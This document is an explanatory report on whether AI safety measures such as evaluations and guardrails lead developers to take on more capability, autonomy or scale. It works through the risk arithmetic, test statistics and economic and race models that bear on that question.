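# Do AI safety measures shift danger to where it is not measured?

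## What the claim says and how risk is measured

AI developers use several kinds of measure to keep their systems from causing harm. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, testers might send a chatbot several hundred dangerous requests and count how often it complies. A guardrail blocks harmful use or behavior, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests or by filtering its answers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Frontier safety policies are rules that developers publish for their most capable models, setting out which safeguards are required for dangerous capabilities. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes them as the first plans for managing catastrophic risk that major AI companies shared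 with the public. Twelve companies published one in 2025, according to *Second key update*, a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report by Australia's Department of Industry.

The claim is that AI safety measures can work as intended and still leave people no safer, or less safe. A developer who sees fewer failures may release a more capable model, let it act with less human checking, or sell it to many more customers. If tests and monitoring capture the new danger poorly, the reported figures keep improving while the danger grows. The claim combines two older ideas. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. Displacement is the movement of danger from what people measure or limit to what they do not.

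Versions of the argument have circulated for some years. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) expected people to adjust their use of AI to how safe it is, so he worried more about systems that behave well enough to look attractive than about systems too unreliable to be useful. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argued that company leaders hold back a system while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving the visible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the ones leaders cannot see. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) makes the claim most bluntly, stating that a safety intervention "redistributes risk across registers of varying visibility". That is too strong as a general law, because the shift may not happen or may be too small to matter.

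### The four links

The claim is a chain, and each link needs evidence of its own:

1. A safety measure lowers the failure rate that people observe.
2. Someone responds by taking on more capability, autonomy or scale than they would have without the measure.
3. The added danger lies where measurement is weak.
4. Total expected harm rises, or the harm in the tail does, the tail being the rare, very harmful outcomes at the far end of the range of possible losses.

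The first three can all be true while the fourth is false. Suppose a filter cuts failures per user tenfold, and the developer responds by doubling its number of users, with all the new ones in a poorly monitored market. If the new users resemble the old ones, total harm still falls by 80%. Evidence that developers take more risks when they have a safety measure is useful, but it doesn't show that the measure backfired.

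The second link has drawn the most suspicion. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, one reader distrusted any argument of the form "if we improve this, people will respond badly, so we should not improve it". Another replied that the familiar case against research on AI capabilities has the same form, since that research also does harm only if somebody deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. Both have a point, because the form of the argument is sound but it depends entirely on a prediction about other people's behavior.

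The third link depends on a distinction between hazard and measured risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has occurred. Measured risk is the part of risk that tests, monitoring or incident counts capture. An AI agent with standing access to a company's payment system is a hazard from the day it gets that access, even if the incident log stays empty for a year.

### Exposure, failure rate and severity

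Whether harm rises overall is a question of arithmetic:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × average severity

Exposure is how much people use a system, with what permissions and in what settings. In calculations, it is the number of uses. It includes internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company. The failure rate is the share of uses that go wrong, and severity is the harm each failure does. This split comes from road safety. In *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, Nilsson (2004) analyzed accidents by exposure, risk and consequence. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* page still uses these three factors to explain numbers of deaths and injuries.

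Now take an invented AI product whose developer adds a good guardrail and then expands.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4 times as many |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | one tenth |
| Failures per month | 100 | 40 | down 60% |
| Average harm per failure | $1,000 | $5,000 | 5 times as much |
| Expected harm per month | $100,000 | $200,000 | doubled |

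The reported rate looks excellent, and the incident count fell by more than half even though usage quadrupled. But total harm doubled, which is visible only when each incident is weighted by its severity. With a tenfold safety gain, total harm is back at its original level once exposure multiplied by severity has grown tenfold.

Offset is the share of a safety gain that riskier behavior cancels. In the same example, if nothing else had changed, the guardrail would have cut monthly harm from $100,000 to $10,000, a gain of $90,000. If expansion brings harm back up to $40,000, the offset is partial, at one third of the gain. If harm returns to $100,000, the offset is full, and if it reaches $200,000, the offset is more than full, at about 211%. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on Risk Compensation*, argues that all three are possible in theory and that more than full offset should sometimes be expected,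 but he also observes that safety efforts, when measured, usually have some effect in the intended direction.

Even a full offset can be worthwhile. Trammell notes that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. The formula measures harm but omits what people gained by accepting it.

If severity rises while the failure rate falls, the most likely reason is that AI systems have more autonomy. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer networks, mistakes by an assistant that only advises mostly waste time, whereas an agent with authority to change the network can make an unsafe change that is hard to reverse. The survey offers this as a qualitative design rule, without measurements to support it. In *Quantifying Automation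 Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) express the same idea as a formula that splits the expected loss per decision into the probability of failure, the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of that harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that in 2012 installed software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff could stop it. They estimate that quicker shut-off controls and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. They assumed the probabilities behind this estimate, so the example illustrates how autonomy can increase losses but does not measure the effect.

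Others have tried to track capability, autonomy and scale directly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an index that multiplies a model's effective training compute by an autonomy score and a reach score, each between 0 and 1. Both scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. The index can therefore miss a sector-wide increase in autonomy, because the autonomy scores stay the same if every developer gives its agents more freedom at the same time.

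Multiplying uses by failures per use and harm per failure gives total harm by definition. The calculation can still mislead in two ways. The factors may come from different settings, for instance when testers measure the failure rate on chat but the growth in use comes from agents. One factor may also change with another. Srivastava and Sah have to assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, and they concede that heavy automation may bring more decisions, and with them more unusual cases.

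Average harm can also fall while the risk of a very large loss rises. For example, a change might cut routine harm from $100,000 a month to $10,000 but add a 1-in-100 monthly chance of a $5 million loss. Expected harm would fall to $60,000 a month, but the tail, meaning rare and severe losses, would be much worse, and in most months nobody would see any sign of it. This is why the fourth link includes the tail separately.

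### What a clean test result can show

Exposure is fairly easy to count. The failure rate has to come from tests or monitoring, and tests soon lose statistical power as failures get rarer. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* tests with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits these statistics to work from 1934 and 1983.

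So 3,000 clean tests put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact requirement as 2,995.) Over 10 million uses, that upper limit still allows up to 10,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. With this method, testers would need about 30 million clean tests to lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses.

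Existing test sets are far smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur audited has 2,100 questions, and a model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass that test without a failure 81% of the time. Seven of the eight sets are still large enough to meet the 95% standard for a harm that occurs once in a hundred uses, which takes 299 tests without a failure. The rarer the harm, the less information a clean result gives. A guardrail that works well therefore makes the remaining failures so rare that an ordinary benchmark can no longer distinguish a good system from a very good one.

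Rare failures become regular events at scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will produce about one harmful answer a day. They also put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. The increase shows how many questions that looked safe had a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. The 74% is not a failure rate, however, and few users ask the same question 10,000 times.

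Testers can estimate rare risks by methods other than counting clean results. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference, which lets them estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source.

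All of this arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the set carries only about 29% of the information its size suggests. At that rate, 3,000 prompts give as much information as fewer than 900 independent ones.

Worse, tests put no bound on the risk in a kind of situation that testers never sampled. Three thousand clean conversations in English, or even three million, do not by themselves bound the risk from an agent with a company's passwords. More generally, Kaur proves that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result places "no upper bound" on harm in deployment.

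Testers can do better if they draw their tests from real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that statisticians use to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to an unrecorded species. The adapted procedure updates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and testing stops once that limit is low enough. The limit covers how often new kinds of failure appear, but not how severe they are. The procedure also requires a fixed pattern of use, known well enough that testers can sample from it or correct their results towards it. The second link of the claim matters here, because a developer who takes a low limit as grounds for giving the system new permissions has changed the pattern of use, and the limit no longer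 applies.

### Two claims that sound similar

The most interesting form of the claim about shifting danger assumes that safety measures work and concerns how people respond to them. Some critics instead hold that the measures do not work, and the evidence on that is mixed: Australia's Department of Industry reports that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) mixes two concerns. It warns that operators may use safety features to justify riskier behavior, which is risk compensation. It also warns that a more accurate classifier may perfect automated surveillance, which would be harmful even if nobody changed their behavior.

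*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that safety work makes an eventual failure worse. It compares safety work to giving chalk to a climber who will eventually fall, which only makes her fall from higher up. The conclusion follows if a serious failure will happen regardless and will be worse the more powerful the system is. The claim in this report does not assume that failure is certain, and it allows that a safety measure might prevent it.

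The other view to distinguish from the claim is that developers would have advanced at the same pace without the safety measures. If so, the second link fails, and the table above has to be read differently. Suppose the developer was always going to quadruple its users and move into work where mistakes cost five times as much. Expected harm would then have reached $2 million a month without the guardrail, compared with $200,000 with it. The guardrail therefore prevented 90% of the expected harm, even though expected harm still doubled from one period to the next. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish this case from one in which the guardrail led the developer to expand, because that requires knowing what the developer would have done without it.

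A commenter on Trammell's essay raised this objection, arguing that compensation requires people who are holding back out of concern for safety, and that AI developers did not seem to be. Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024. He expected restraint to matter more once systems offered very large benefits along with large risks, and compensation to grow with it.

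## How added safety can lead one developer to take more risk

Trammell expects compensation to grow, based on a small mathematical model. The model has only one developer, since competition complicates the result. People outside the company do some safety work, and the developer then decides what to deploy. The deployed system either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe.

The model has four quantities:

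- S is the amount of safety work.
- C is capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. One unit of C is whatever increase adds one unit to the developer's utility if nothing goes wrong. Some useful AI plainly poses no threat of catastrophe, so C = 0 stands for the most capable system that is still free of that risk.
- P is the probability of survival, meaning that no catastrophe happens.
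- k is how much better the developer thinks life without the risky system is than a catastrophe.

A catastrophe counts as zero, so life without the system is worth k and a successful deployment is worth C + k. Trammell assumes that survival depends on the ratio of capability to safety work:

P = exp(−C/S)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The developer chooses C to make P × (C + k) as large as possible. The derivative with respect to C is exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero when C + k = S. The developer's best choice is therefore C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Putting that choice back into the survival formula gives

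P = exp(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is positive, this probability falls as S rises. Suppose k = 1:

| Safety work S | Capability chosen C | Survival P | Developer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 |

At S = 1, the developer deploys nothing risky and survival is certain. Doubling safety work to S = 2 makes a risky system worth deploying, and survival drops to 61%. If safety work doubled again and the developer kept C at 1, survival would rise to 78%. But the developer raises C to 3, so survival falls to 47%, an offset of about 178%. With still more safety work, survival continues to fall towards 1/e, or about 37%.

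The chance of survival falls even if the developer is neither careless nor confused. The developer's expected utility rises in every row, because it gains more from the extra capability than it loses from the extra risk. Anyone who shared its values would also welcome the safety work.

The effect depends on the order of events. If the developer fixed C before outsiders added safety work, the chance of survival would simply rise. Trammell thinks reality is a mixture of the two sequences. He leaves out what economists call crowding out, another way outside safety work can be wasted, in which the developer does less safety work of its own.

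### Safety as a price cut

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to a shopper. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper. People will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number, depending on their tastes. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Safety work is like the better farming, because doubling S lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival, which halves the risk per unit of capability.

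A small increase in capability raises the payoff from success by a percentage proportional to 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a percentage proportional to 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two percentages are equal, so when S doubles, C + k must double too. If k is zero, C doubles and survival stays the same. If k is positive, C must more than double because k does not grow, and survival falls. In the table, S doubles from 2 to 4 while C triples from 1 to 3.

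The size of the effect depends on the survival formula. Trammell also tries P = 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, the offset is again complete, and survival stays at two thirds. With k = 1, survival is 0.89 at S = 1, 0.80 at S = 5 and 0.75 at S = 16, so more safety work still lowers survival, but less steeply than under the first formula. He mentions a third formula, P = S/(C + S), under which the developer's expected utility rises with every increase in C once S exceeds k. The developer then has no best choice unless something else limits capability.

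The effect also depends on which systems the safety work improves. Safety work can encourage a developer to build more capable systems if it makes those systems safer along with modest ones, but not if it makes only modest systems safer. Trammell suggests favoring work that improves only modest systems where compensation is a concern, though he adds that there are other good reasons to work on the safety of the most powerful systems.

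### When there is a limit to useful capability

In the basic model, more capability always brings the developer more utility, without limit. Trammell considers this unrealistic. More capability also costs more, so at some point a developer would stop adding it even if safety were no concern.

Suppose that point is C = 3, with k still equal to 1. The developer behaves as before until S reaches 4, and survival falls from 1.00 to 0.47. After that the developer cannot raise C any further, so more safety work increases survival, to 0.61 at S = 6, 0.74 at S = 10 and 0.90 at S = 30. The plot of survival against safety work is U-shaped. Moderate progress on safety leaves the world more exposed to catastrophe than none, and in this example survival returns to 0.61 only at three times the amount of safety work at which it first fell to that level.

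Aviation seems to have followed this path. The first big safety improvements on the Wright brothers' prototypes created an industry, which led to many more crashes. Later improvements greatly lowered the chance of a crash on each flight. By then airlines had little to gain from recklessness, since ignoring safety altogether would only have let them sell slightly cheaper tickets.

Trammell also compares heroin and alcohol. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous, and it causes fewer deaths. He thinks that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people. People use far less heroin than they would if it were harmless, so making it safer could greatly increase its use. He expects the same contrast between motor racing, where a little more speed can win, and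 ordinary driving.

Trammell acknowledges that a hard limit makes the change too abrupt. In the example, capability rises one for one with safety work up to S = 4 and then stops rising. He thinks it more likely that making planes 1% safer would still lead people to fly more or take less care, but by much less than 1%.

A second model, built for a different purpose, gives a similar result. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) studies a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it against security breaches. More capable AI makes each unit of deployment more productive, but the firm gives it wider access to data and systems, so a breach does more damage. In the model, if better containment reduces the damage a breach can do, the firm deploys more AI and spends less on defense per unit of deployment, and the probability of a breach rises.

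Choi's formulas show how this can affect total losses. Take a firm with an AI capability of 4 and an organizational readiness, meaning how well its processes suit AI, of 3. Now cut Choi's index of breach severity from 2.25 to 1:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of a breach | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Damage if a breach happens | 18 | 16 |
| Expected loss from breaches | 6 | 8 |

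With deployment and defense unchanged, the expected loss would have fallen to about 2.7, so the offset is 160%. Profit quadruples, from 2 to 8. If the severity index falls further, to 0.25, the expected loss returns to 6. The loss approaches zero as severity does, because even a firm with no security worries would stop at a deployment of 7. Choi presents the growth in deployment as good news and a reason to treat better containment as an investment that makes wider use possible. That growth is good for the firm, but it may not be for customers whose data leaks in the additional breaches.

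### Whose values and whose losses

In Trammell's basic model, whether safety work backfires depends on k. If k is zero, the developer regards life without the system as no better than catastrophe, and the chance of survival stays at 37% regardless of safety work. If k is negative, the developer regards life without the system as worse than catastrophe, and safety work raises the chance of survival, though from a low level. With k = −1, survival is 14% at S = 1 and 33% at S = 10.

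Few people would say that ordinary life is worse than catastrophe, and Trammell takes a positive k to be the usual case. A small k is easier to imagine than a negative one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A developer who shares this view has a small k, because life without the system is worth little to them compared with what success could bring. With k = 0.1, the probability of survival is only 39% at S = 2, and it falls to 37% at S = 10. Safety work backfires very little with such a developer, mostly because the developer was already taking enormous risks.

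The public may value life without the system more than the developer does. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. This happens because part of the harm falls on people who have no say in the decision (an externality).

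Trammell's formulas can be used to calculate the size of the valley. Suppose the developer's k stays at 1 and the public's k is 5, but the public otherwise gains from capability just as the developer does. At S = 1, with nothing risky deployed, the public's expected utility is 5. It falls to 3.6 at S = 2, is still only 3.8 at S = 4, and returns to 5 at about S = 8. At S = 10 the public is better off than at the start, even though the probability of survival is only 41%. Safety work can therefore lower the probability of survival without leaving the public worse off by its own standards, but over part of the range it can do both.

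*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay, finds a similar conflict over when to deploy a superintelligent system. Waiting allows more safety work but leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war, that the system might prevent. If the deployment risk falls at a rate *a* per year and the background risk is *b* per year, the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk has fallen to *b*/(*a* + *b*). With the essay's figures of 10% for *a* and 0.1% for *b*, humanity should wait until the deployment risk is about 1%. A government that put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year would deploy at about 9%. The essay concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase existential risk if it lowers the deployment risk enough for a selfish actor to deploy, but not enough that humanity should.

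However, the technique causes harm only if a more careful group would otherwise have deployed first, at lower risk. A selfish government acting alone would eventually reach its 9% threshold anyway, so the technique mostly makes it deploy earlier.

### What the developer believes

So far the developer has known its chances exactly. Suppose instead that it believes S is twice its true value. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it chooses C = 3, while an accurate developer would choose C = 1, and the true probability of survival is 22% instead of 61%. Doubling the safety work lowers survival further, to 17%. Overestimating S by a constant factor makes the danger much greater, but it does not change whether safety work helps or hurts.

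Errors about what additional safety work achieves are different because they can change the direction of the effect. When k = 0, an accurate developer offsets every gain exactly, so if S rises from 1 to 4, it quadruples capability and survival stays at 37%. A developer that thinks the progress allows sixteen times the capability will go that far, and survival falls to 2%. One that thinks it allows only a doubling will stop there, and survival rises to 61%. So, considering compensation alone, safety progress helps most when developers underestimate it. Guest and colleagues worry about the opposite case, a "false sense of security", in which work that looks more effective than it is may persuade companies and governments to skip other precautions.

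An evaluation doesn't make a system safer by itself, so in the model it changes the developer's estimate of S but not S. Trammell therefore sees evaluations as a way to reduce risk without leading the developer to take more risk in response, at least where the people in charge underestimate the danger. If an evaluation corrected the developer that thought S was twice its true value, the chance of survival would rise from 22% to 61%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws a similar distinction between evaluating a system and making it safe. It calls deployment safe only while a developer's capability stays within the range that the developer can handle safely. Evaluation tracks both capability and that range, but somebody still has to hold capability back.

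Good news has the opposite effect. A developer that believed S was 1 when it was really 2 would deploy nothing risky. If it then learned the true value from an evaluation, it would move to C = 1, and the chance of survival would fall from 100% to 61%. An accurate evaluation can thus lead a developer acting sensibly to take more risk. A clean result from a test too small to detect rare failures could have the same effect, with less justification.

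### The delay before developers respond

Developers also take time to respond to added safety. When safety work doubles from 2 to 4 in the first table, survival rises to 78% and stays there until the developer has built and deployed something more capable, then falls to 47%. The formula leaves out this delay because it contains a single deployment decision. But a long delay is a benefit when harms can happen in any month, and Trammell recommends looking for safety work that developers will be slow to exploit.

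The delay also makes compensation hard to detect. A researcher who publishes a safety technique and sees no change in releases a month later has learned little about whether developers will compensate. In the example, a study that ended during the delay would measure a gain of 17 percentage points from the safety work, although the eventual effect was a loss of 13 points.

### Whether developers are holding back

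The commenter on Trammell's essay raised the main objection to applying any of this to AI, which is that developers may not be holding back now, so safety work would not make them less cautious. The commenter thought this might never change, in which case safety work is simply good.

In the model, too, a developer that has already reached the limit of useful capability keeps all the benefit of further safety work. This is the rising half of the U. In the example, it starts with only a 47% chance of survival, but more safety work is plainly worth having there.

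The commenter did think compensation would matter if everyone were one day holding back out of fear, because earlier safety research might leave them less afraid. Even then, the commenter thought, the greatest danger would come from the least worried developer, so it would help if developers agreed on how large the risks were. Much technical safety work contributes to that agreement, so it would be useful even where compensation was strongest.

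Trammell attributed the lack of restraint in 2024 to AI systems being neither very capable nor very dangerous. A developer that could build a system offering utopia, but with a large risk of catastrophe, would probably stop far below the limit of useful capability it could reach. Safety work could then lead it to build much more capable systems.

The disagreement is therefore a factual one about how much safety concerns hold developers back. Companies have since held back some models on safety grounds, so the 2024 answer may be out of date. But a company that delays a product because it lacks chips or customers, rather than over safety, won't speed up when its safety team succeeds.

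### What observers could check

Restraint is probably the easiest of these conditions to observe. For example, a company may keep a finished model from the public for safety reasons, or withhold permissions from its agents until a safeguard is ready. Choi measures restraint by the "security discount", the deployment a firm would choose if breaches caused no losses minus the deployment it actually chooses. In the worked example, the improvement reduces the discount from 5 to 3. An outsider can see what the firm deploys but has to estimate what it would have deployed without the risk, perhaps from similar uses in which failures do little harm.

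Observers could also test whether a particular safeguard reduces the risk added by giving a system more autonomy. They could measure failure rates with and without the safeguard at several levels of autonomy, and check whether it still works at the highest. Prices and sales would give some idea of whether customers want more capability than they are getting. To find out whether developers overrate their safeguards, observers could compare the failure rates developers predict before a release with those that monitoring finds afterwards.

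These methods work for common failures. They are much less useful for catastrophes, where the link between safety work and survival is mostly guesswork. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard in 2.9 months, but that figure comes from fitting a model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator could observe how a company divides its computing power between safety and capability research, but that would not show how much protection the safety research provides.

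The developer's values are even harder to observe. Its public statements give some indication of k, but a company has reasons to sound cautious. In Trammell's model, a developer first deploys a risky system when S passes k, so anyone who knew S at that point could infer k.

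## How competition between developers changes the effect

A developer with rivals has a further reason to trade extra safety for performance, because a competitor may get ahead if it doesn't. It also bears only part of the harm from a disaster, and the rest falls on its rivals and the public. Models of such races start from the safety-performance tradeoff. With a given amount of safety knowledge, a developer can build a modest system that is fairly safe or a more powerful one that is less safe. New safety knowledge makes both systems safer, and each developer then decides how much of the improvement to keep and how much to trade for power or speed.

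A race can also be dangerous simply because rivals underinvest in safety. This differs from compensation, and safety research from outside would still help. Some race models include only underinvestment, so they do not support the claim that safety measures shift danger.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has level 1, 2 or 3 knowledge of the technology. In every period, it has some chance of moving up a level and then decides whether to deploy. Below level 3, the most powerful version a state can build carries a substantial risk of disaster. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version, which is safer but less likely to win. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. This makes waiting attractive,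 but the rival may win in the meantime.

The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. Here *e*, a number between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the states, or how much each minds the other's victory.

In one of the paper's examples, a leader at level 2 faces a laggard at level 1. Enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk, and each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level. The paper reports how the states behave, and its formulas give the overall risk:

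| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
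| 10% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 11% |

Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely. In the top row, neither state uses that version, so making it safer has no direct benefit to offset the change in behavior. Once its risk is below about 17%, both states use it at every stage, and any further improvement lowers the overall risk. But even if its risk fell to 6%, the overall risk would be about 6%, still higher than when the version's risk was 25%.

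These figures are a best case because they assume the states settle on the least dangerous pair of strategies that neither wants to abandon. Bitter enemies deploy dangerous versions sooner, so safety improvements start to help them sooner. Friendlier rivals start out more restrained, so they can lose more of that restraint, but lower enmity never raises the overall risk in the model. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with more than two racers and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

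Their real-world example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back for fear of killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remain. The model's simplicity may partly explain the size of the reversal, though. Each state has only a few versions to choose from, so a small change in risk can move it from waiting straight to the most powerful one.

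### When rivals are already at full performance

In 2022 Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for exploring models of AI competition, released a web app based on work by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others. In the app, rivals choose a point on a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. A safety advance raises the curve, and rivals move along it towards higher performance. This competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. It can even leave safety lower than before the advance, but Modeling Cooperation calls that highly unlikely in practice. That would require an advance that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins.

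The result changes once firms reach the performance boundary (the app's term), where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Any further safety advance then lowers risk, as it does for a single developer at the limit of useful capability. Firms that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the boundary already, so safety research may help most where developers are least cautious. Among firms that are holding back on performance, a small safety advance may encourage recklessness, and only the largest advances are sure to help.

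The boundary may move. Modeling Cooperation notes that if a safety advance also helps researchers invent more powerful systems, some compensation will return, though probably less than among firms that were far from the boundary.

### Racing against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms can race at top speed or keep level with the threshold, which the paper calls pacing.

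A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, either can be stable.
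- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard rate of 1.2, the firms can pace indefinitely and face no danger. If a safety measure cuts the hazard rate to 0.4, the firms race instead, with a 33% chance of disaster in each unit of time. Since they never slow down, a disaster is eventually certain.

Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes possible again at a hazard rate of 0.4. Firms that pace can advance faster, so they give up less by not racing. In this model, safety work encourages racing if it makes overshooting the threshold less dangerous, and encourages restraint if it raises the threshold sooner. Real research may do both, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

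Pacing also depends on what rivals can see. If firms keep new models internal for a while, one can build a lead before the other notices. Between the two cutoffs, pacing may then continue only if this delay is short enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can permanently stop developing a technology. The danger comes from advancing the technology, and a firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has already built. A firm stops when the hazard rate equals the percentage rate at which further progress would raise its profits. Suppose profits grow at a rate of 0.5, and the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.25 with each unit of technology. The firms then stop at level 2, and the chance of disaster along the way is 39%. If safety work halved the hazard rate at every level and the firms still stopped at level 2, that chance would fall to 22%. But with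 the lower hazard rate they continue to level 4, which raises the chance to 63%, an offset of about 238%.

In this example, a monopolist would stop at the same two levels, so rivalry does not cause the offset. Competition adds danger when firms cannot quickly see that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may keep going until a disaster happens.

In Choi's single-firm model, compensation can be much larger than in the earlier example. If breaches are costly and better AI comes with wider access to the firm's systems, the firm may respond to better AI by deploying less of it. With an organizational readiness of 3 and a breach severity of 4, raising AI capability from 1 to 2 cuts deployment from 1 to about 0.34. If the firm then halves the severity through better governance (tighter control over what the AI can access), deployment rises to 2 and expected losses from breaches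 rise from about 1 to 4.

### How much racing labs give back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much computing power to use for capability research. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists. At full speed, it takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If a rule made every lab use the same share of its computing power for capability research, and set that share to maximize the labs' joint payoff, the race would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

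Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, which only offsets the loss from waiting. A racing lab requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again offset the loss from waiting, and 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

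That last figure comes from calibration rather than measurement. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, which means the contest accounts for whatever the other forces cannot. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order in which the forces are removed. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the labs count all of their own hazard eliminates only 39%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the two shares are 69% and 20%.

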